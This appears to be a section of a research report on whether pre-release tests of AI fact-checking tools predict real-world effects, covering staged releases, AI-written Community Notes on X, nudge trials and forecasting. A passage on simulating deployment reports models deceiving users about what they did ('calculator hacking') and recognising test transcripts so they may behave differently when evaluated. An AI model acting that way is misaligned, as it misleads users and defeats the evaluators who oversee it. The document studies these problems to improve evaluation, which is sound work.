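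Many questions have no known answer, so testers can't score readers' conclusions about them. Testers can instead ask about checkable facts that matter to the conclusion. For example, readers may reasonably disagree about how strictly to regulate the factory, but after reading the article about the heatwave, they should be able to say whether their own river ever got as hot as the one in the study.

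## Whether tests before release predict effects after it

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the claims, put the tool in front of people and paid them for their attention. Advocates of field evaluation, which measures a tool on real users in its real setting, object that this setup leaves out much of what determines whether a tool helps. A resident who comes across the factory's article on a phone may skim it in ten seconds, suspect nothing and never open a fact-checker.

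Suppose a fact-checking tool has a differential balance of +10 points when testers tell people to use it. If only a fifth of its users open it when they meet a doubtful claim, and it changes nothing for the others, its balance across all users is +2. Testers need about 17,800 people per cell to detect a balance of +2, 25 times as many as for +10. The people who open it may also be careful readers who gain less than the average participant in an experiment, or they may check only claims they already want to reject.

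The timing of a correction also matters, because in an experiment it usually arrives with the claim, but in ordinary use it may arrive after the reader has moved on. People in ordinary use also rarely find out who was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to distrust a misleading model only when they received the correct answers.

Researchers know little about how much these differences matter. *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025) observes that almost all research on correcting misinformation relies on crowdsourcing, questionnaires and laboratory simulations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned expert review, describes an "evaluation gap" for AI in general, where scores on standard tests don't reliably predict how a system behaves with real users and some failures appear only after release.

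But real use is a poor test in other ways, because the results come only after the tool has reached people, nobody has sorted the claims into true and false, and people's beliefs may change for reasons unrelated to the tool.

### Releasing a tool in stages

In a staged release, the builder first gives the tool to a small random share of users and compares them with users who don't have it yet. The builder decides in advance what to measure and what result would make them withdraw the tool, and offers it to more people only if the results are good enough.

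Suppose a news app has 400,000 readers. Its builder switches the tool on for a random 20,000 of them and picks another 20,000 as a comparison group. Two weeks later, the app asks both groups about one true and one false claim from the local news, such as whether a heatwave killed the fish. If 5% reply, the builder has about 1,000 answers for each claim in each group, and the margin of error on the balance is about 6 points either way. A test of this size can catch a tool that does serious harm, but it can't detect a balance of +2.

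The comparison has to include everyone who got the tool, even those who never opened it. People who open a fact-checker differ from people who don't, so comparing these two groups would lose the benefit of random assignment. Randomising readers doesn't work well for a tool that labels posts, because someone who sees a label may stop sharing the post with people in the comparison group. The platform can instead choose at random which posts are eligible for a label.

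*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* illustrates why builders should fix their measures in advance. The study used ads to target 967,640 X users with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video, and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. But the researchers could get statistically significant effects in opposite directions depending on whether they looked at the first hour, the first six hours or the first day. Someone who chose the time window after seeing the results could have reported either a success or a failure from the same noise.

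Builders also need to start recording who saw what on the first day. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that if developers don't collect information about exposure and failures from the beginning, it may be impossible to recover once the system is in use.

A condition for withdrawal should include a number, such as a balance below −5 points after 4,000 answers, and a schedule for checking it. If the builder checks the accumulating results ten times at the usual 5% threshold, a harmless tool has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. A builder might accept that risk, since withdrawing a harmless tool for a month usually does less harm than leaving a harmful one in place.

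Contributors to X's Community Notes can write notes saying that a post is not misleading. In March 2022, X stopped giving these notes a status because raters often called them unhelpful, saying the post didn't need a note. X changed the rating form in October, resumed the statuses in limited circumstances, and extended them in November (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). It still never shows these notes to readers.

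Wack and Warren checked the reason for the pause against the ratings. In 2022, raters gave that complaint in 11.2% of unhelpful ratings of these notes, but in 49.4% of unhelpful ratings of notes that called a post misleading. The comparison is rough, partly because the new form removed the complaint as an option for the paused notes. Still, if X had written down a condition that compared the two kinds of note, it would have had to look at both figures before acting.

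A small release can also miss how liars would adapt to the tool, because they have little reason to study one that protects 5% of readers. Early results may look good simply because nobody has tried to get round it, so models of adversaries and trials with paid deceivers are still necessary, however well the first stage goes.

### AI-written notes on X

Earlier evaluations of AI-written fact-checks relied on benchmarks, experts or paid workers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested them on X, a live social network. From November 2025 to January 2026, an AI writer produced 1,614 community notes on 1,597 posts that users had flagged. For each post, a version of Grok, X's AI model, searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. X labelled these notes as AI-written. People had written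 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts, and 42,521 contributors gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings.

Li and Bakker grouped the raters by the viewpoint that X's algorithm infers from past ratings. The table gives the average ratings that their statistical model implies, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
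| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, although right-leaning raters preferred them only slightly. The preference was also slight when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same score in 71.0% of these comparisons, scored the AI note higher in 15.8%, and scored the human note higher in 13.2%.

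Yet only 13.1% of the AI notes reached public display, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. This was partly because X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they notice something wrong. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. The median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51.

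To allow for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes also passed the display threshold slightly more often (2.4% compared with 1.9%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Timing may not explain the whole gap in the original display rates. About half of the posts with an AI note had no human note, perhaps because people saw nothing to correct.

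Raters' complaints support this suspicion. Raters said the post didn't need a note in 36.6% of the ratings of AI notes that weren't fully favourable, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it, even though GPT-5-mini had already skipped 29.0% of the posts as unlikely to mislead anyone. A test that uses only serious factual claims would not reveal this fault.

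We can't tell from these results whether the AI notes were more accurate. Raters credited AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% compared with 51.2%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15.4% compared with 22.3%). But they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones, in 24.0% and 22.6% of the less favourable ratings. The AI notes seem to have won on sourcing and tone. A false note written in calm language with a link to a news agency could win the same way, and so could a note made up of true but misleading statements.

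Nobody measured what readers of the posts believed afterwards either, so the experiment provides no data for any of the four cells of a balance table. To fill them, X would have to show some notes to a random half of readers, and independent fact-checkers would have to judge the posts and the notes. Li and Bakker did establish that earlier offline studies, which had found AI notes as good as human ones or better, correctly predicted the direction of the ratings. Those studies could not have predicted the display rate, because it depended on X's rules.

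### How often people doubt true claims

Public requests to Grok give some idea of which claims people bring to a fact-checker. X users often reply to a post by asking Grok whether it is true, and Wack and Warren collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026. After leaving out deleted posts and replies, they had 29,294 posts that users had asked about. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% to be true.

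The verdicts are Grok's own, and Grok makes mistakes. Wack and Warren checked a sample with an AI system from the company Perplexity, which agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones that it could resolve. Using Perplexity's judgements instead would change the share of true posts only to 50.2%. Some of the people asking were mocking the poster rather than looking for an answer, but leaving out requests that seemed insincere made little difference.

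For a tool that people choose to consult, a test with equal numbers of true and false claims therefore seems about right, at least on X. A test of software that marks up everything a person reads needs a higher share of true claims. A test with only true and false claims also leaves out those that get a mixed answer, which Grok gave for 20.0% of the posts it answered about.

This estimate also makes the results of the experiments on online searching look worse. If people looked up true and false articles in the proportions found on X, searching as in the second experiment by Aslett and colleagues would reduce correct judgements by about 2.4 per 100.

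Most correction systems do little to help someone who doubts a true claim. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X displayed none of them because its code blocks such notes. Raters had marked these notes helpful more often than the notes that called posts misleading. Professional fact-checkers can publish "true" verdicts, but only 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true".

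Suppose a builder tests an AI note-writer on equal numbers of true and false posts, and it raises belief in the true ones by 10 points and lowers belief in the false ones by 10, for a balance of +20. If the platform displays only notes that call a post misleading, users will get at most the 10-point drop in belief in false posts. The benefit may be smaller still, because warnings on some posts can make people doubt other posts that are true. The test therefore has to apply the platform's display rules as well as the tool's verdicts.

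Wack and Warren's data show another difference from the laboratory. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. X displayed a note on only 3.3% of the questioned posts, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

### From published trials to public services

The largest comparison of research results with effects at scale comes from outside misinformation research. Governments have set up "nudge units" to influence behaviour through small changes, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared every trial by two of the largest American units with trials of nudges in academic journals. In the journals, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points in the nudge units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people.

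DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the five-sixths drop in effect size between academic journals and nudge units to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, such as their subject and how they work. In the working paper by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), the median nudge in the journals had 484 people in its group, enough to detect reliably only an effect of 6.3 percentage points or more. The median nudge in the nudge units had 10,006 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.8 points. Small studies reach statistical significance mostly when luck inflates the result, and the working paper estimated that researchers were only about a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if its result wasn't significant.

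The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose many versions of a tool each have a true balance of +2, and the builder tests each with 364 people per cell, which gives a standard error of 5 points. About one version in 17 will show a statistically significant benefit, and the measured balances of those versions will average about +12. If the builder releases them, the benefit will seem to shrink sharply in real use, although neither the tool nor its users have changed. Testing those versions again with new people before release would have exposed most of the exaggeration.

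### Misinformation experiments on real platforms

Some methods of fighting misinformation have gone through both surveys and field trials. Accuracy prompts are short messages that remind people to consider whether something is true before they share it. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) tested these prompts on 33 million Facebook users and 75,763 Twitter users, with random comparison groups on both platforms. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested "inoculation" videos, which teach people to recognise manipulative techniques, in six controlled studies and a trial on YouTube. These tests came before the advertising campaigns on X.

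| Method | Surveys or published trials | Real services and platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges | 8.7 points more people act | 1.4 points more |
| Accuracy prompts | 9.4% less sharing of false claims | Facebook: 2.6% fewer people sharing misinformation in the next hour, no detectable change over three weeks. Twitter: 3.7% to 6.3% fewer |
| Inoculation videos | Better recognition of manipulation, better discernment | YouTube: better recognition. X: no detectable change in sharing |

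Accuracy prompts reduced misinformation sharing on both platforms, but the effects were smaller than in the survey. The Facebook figure applies to people who had shared misinformation in the previous week. About 2.2% of them would have shared misinformation in the hour after the advertisement, and the prompt reduced this by only 0.06 percentage points. Repetition probably explains some of the difference between the platforms, because the Twitter users saw about three prompts a day, while the Facebook users saw about three in three weeks.

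The Facebook trial is also one of the few field experiments to measure effects on both misinformation and other posts. The prompt reduced misinformation posts by about 3% and other posts by about 0.6%, and the second change could have been due to chance. So the prompt did more than reduce sharing in general. However, the trial measured sharing, which is an imperfect guide to belief.

The inoculation videos show how much a test's predictive value depends on the outcome it measures. The YouTube trial measured whether viewers could name a manipulative technique when surveyed. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the trial's strongest effect had a Cohen's h of 0.13, equivalent to an increase from 50% to about 56%. To simulate the effect on Twitter, that paper had to assume that it would transfer between platforms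 and last a month, and that less susceptible people would share proportionally less misinformation. The YouTube trial provided no support for any of these assumptions.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inoculation videos help people notice a technique for themselves while scrolling. There was already good evidence that people recognise a technique when researchers ask them about it, but the videos had limited effects when people had to notice it unprompted. The null result on X is harder to interpret because X's advertising system matched users to videos only loosely, so many people may never have seen the video meant for them.

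Moving a test closer to ordinary use can also remove an effect. Offer-Westort and colleagues (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested warning flags and links to related articles, which platforms already used, on about 15,000 people inside Facebook Messenger. Neither had an effect on what people said they would share, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects. Reviews of other experiments, mostly surveys, however, have found that warning labels reduce both belief in false claims and willingness to share them.

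### Forecasts by experts and by AI

A builder who can't afford a trial might ask experts to predict its result. DellaVigna and Linos collected such predictions before announcing their results. The median forecaster expected the nudge units' trials to show an effect of 4 percentage points, nearly three times the actual 1.4. People who worked on nudges for a living came closer, with a median of 1.95. The others may have relied too much on the published studies.

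DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found the same tendency in 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted quite well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters did worse. A builder should therefore average many forecasts, and trust them more for ranking versions of a tool than for estimating how much any one version will help.

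AI models can now produce such forecasts cheaply. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they were too large. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of this work, reports a correlation of 0.85 for survey experiments and describes the correlations for field experiments as low. If that pattern holds for reasoning tools, AI forecasts would be less reliable for a tool's effects after release, which its builder most wants to know, than for its effects in survey experiments.

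Newer models may do better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 results from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and an average error of 0.098. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for GPT-5.1, an older model, on the same papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

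For a yes-or-no belief that about 65% of people hold, those errors equal about 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points. A builder could use forecasts this accurate to see that a result of +30 is probably a mistake, but not to tell a balance of +3 from one of −3, especially as the balance is a difference between two effects and errors in both can add up. Vivalt also found that forecasts tended to be more accurate when study plans were longer, so a builder who uses forecasts should describe the tool, its users and the claims in detail.

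### A forecast of AI behaviour that researchers checked

OpenAI has run a test close to what builders of reasoning tools need, though for a different outcome. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a new model would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about what it had done. They took recent ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last reply with one from the new model. An AI grader then counted the misbehaviour. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

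Across 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a naive forecast can correlate well, because some types are far more common than others and tend to stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the method was not clearly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was useful mainly when rates changed, beating that assumption on 8 of the 11 types whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

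Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehavior whose rates changed substantially, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, close to chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time. This suggests that difficult prompts are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave, even though they can reveal the ways it might.

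The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the large errors arose because the simulated environment, including the tools available to the model, didn't match the real one. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

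A builder could use the same method on requests sent to an early version of a reasoning tool. Replaying them through a new version would show how often it invents sources or gives false claims a favourable verdict. This wouldn't show what readers come to believe, since the people in the old conversations can't respond to the new replies. The method also reduces a problem specific to AI, that models can often recognise a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

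### What each test predicts, and for how long

No published study seems to have used any of the four pre-release tests on a reasoning tool and then compared the balance it found with the balance in ordinary use. The evidence on whether the tests predict effects after release is therefore indirect.

| Test | What it has predicted | What nobody has shown | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched claims | Related survey experiments often get the direction right and overstate the size | That a tool's balance in the test resembles its balance in use | After every model change, if the tool writes or argues |
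| Paid deceivers | Which kinds of failure are possible | How often they will happen | When the tool's model changes, or liars get better AI |
| Discernment | Recognition of manipulation when someone asks | That people use the skill unprompted | Tool's verdicts: every model change. Readers' own skill: less often |
| Models of adversaries | Results of simulated attacks | Costs and success rates of real attacks | When the rules or the price of an attempt change |

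Tests on matched claims have the best chance of predicting the direction of an effect, because they measure belief and include both true and false claims. They also force people to use the tool, so the effect will probably be smaller in real use, though we don't know by how much. On platforms, accuracy prompts had roughly a quarter to two thirds of their survey effect while people were seeing them, but they are only one method, and the survey and the platforms measured sharing differently.

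People paid to deceive can show that a damaging lie is possible. Their success rate is a poor guide to how often users will be misled, because that depends on how many people try to deceive them. OpenAI's experience with difficult prompts is another reason not to treat the success rate as a real-world frequency.

Discernment tests predict well when people face a similar question after release to the one in the test. This is true of a fact-checker that answers "is this true?" on request, but not of a lesson that people have to remember as they scroll. The four-week study by Rani and colleagues also suggests that people's unaided judgement may stay flat or get worse even when they do much better with the tool switched on.

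The models of adversaries have the least support, because nobody has published a comparison between the simulated attacks on Community Notes and the cost of a real campaign. Some conclusions in this group should still hold as AI models change. For example, the weakness that Selvam and colleagues found comes from the rating rules.

Results that depend on a model's behaviour can go out of date within months. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o that were seven months apart, and the later one was more persuasive and less accurate. A newer model can also be an improvement, as GPT-5.1 was over GPT-3.5 on true headlines.

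It isn't safe to wait for an official new version before repeating a test. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an AI interviewing system in use and found that the system's performance changed at times when the developers had recorded no release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during a model's time in use than between models, perhaps because of changes to instructions or to what people asked. Their forecasts were also worse when they used old conversations, with a typical error of 2.4-fold for chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ones.

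The builder can run a fixed set of claims through the tool every week, which costs little because it needs no readers. If the verdicts, the sources or the share of accurate sentences change noticeably, a new test with people is worth paying for. The no-tool column also needs updating, because as ordinary chatbots get better at checking claims, a tool can lose its advantage over them even if it stays the same.

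### The study that nobody has run

To learn which tests to trust, researchers would have to run the same tests on many tools before release, follow all of the tools in use, and report how well each test predicted the effects. One tool isn't enough because, if we check only the direction of the effect, almost any test will match a single result by luck about half the time.

It takes many tools to estimate how well a test predicts effects in use. Suppose the measured correlation between the balance in a matched test and the balance in use is 0.5. With 20 tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. With 40 tools it runs from 0.22 to 0.70, and with 100 from 0.34 to 0.63. Few companies have 40 separate products, but versions of one assistant with different instructions, models or displays would count as separate tools, as long as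 their effects differ enough.

Each measurement also has to be precise. If the tools' true balances have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test and the field trial each have a standard error of 5 points, the measured correlation will be only 0.5 even if the true balances in the test and the field are perfectly correlated. A matched test precise enough to detect a 5-point balance needs about 2,160 readers judging ten claims each, so testing 40 tools before release would take about 86,000 readers.

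The researchers would publish their predictions before release, as Williams and colleagues recommend for AI models. They would then give each tool to a random group of users, and to a comparison group later. They would survey both groups about claims that fact-checkers had judged without knowing which tool was involved, and about open questions that events would settle within months. Besides the correlation, they would report how often each test predicted the right direction and how many points of balance in use corresponded to each point in the test. If this last figure were 0.3, a builder who measured +10 before release could expect about +3 afterwards.

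The researchers would have to include tools that did badly in the tests before release. If only the best tools reach users, their test scores will all be similar, and even a good test will seem to predict little. Nobody should release a tool that appears dangerous just to complete a data set, but volunteers could use the mediocre ones for a few weeks and be told the correct answers at the end. The researchers would also have to publish every result, to avoid the selective publication that inflated estimates of the effects of nudges.

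Independent researchers would struggle to do this on a large platform. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a failed experiment that used advertisements on X to encourage people to follow different accounts. It attributes part of the difficulty to high costs, restrictions on data, and an advertising system that often broke and lacked documentation. A company that already runs randomised trials of its own product could do the study far more easily, but outsiders would need access to the predictions and the data to trust the result.

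Researchers could start more cheaply with Community Notes, because X lets people build their own AI note-writers, several are already active, and the ratings are public. They could test each writer on old posts, publish a forecast of how its notes will do, and compare the forecast with the ratings three months later. Those ratings measure helpfulness, so fact-checkers would also have to judge the accuracy of a random sample of each writer's notes, including notes that X never displayed.
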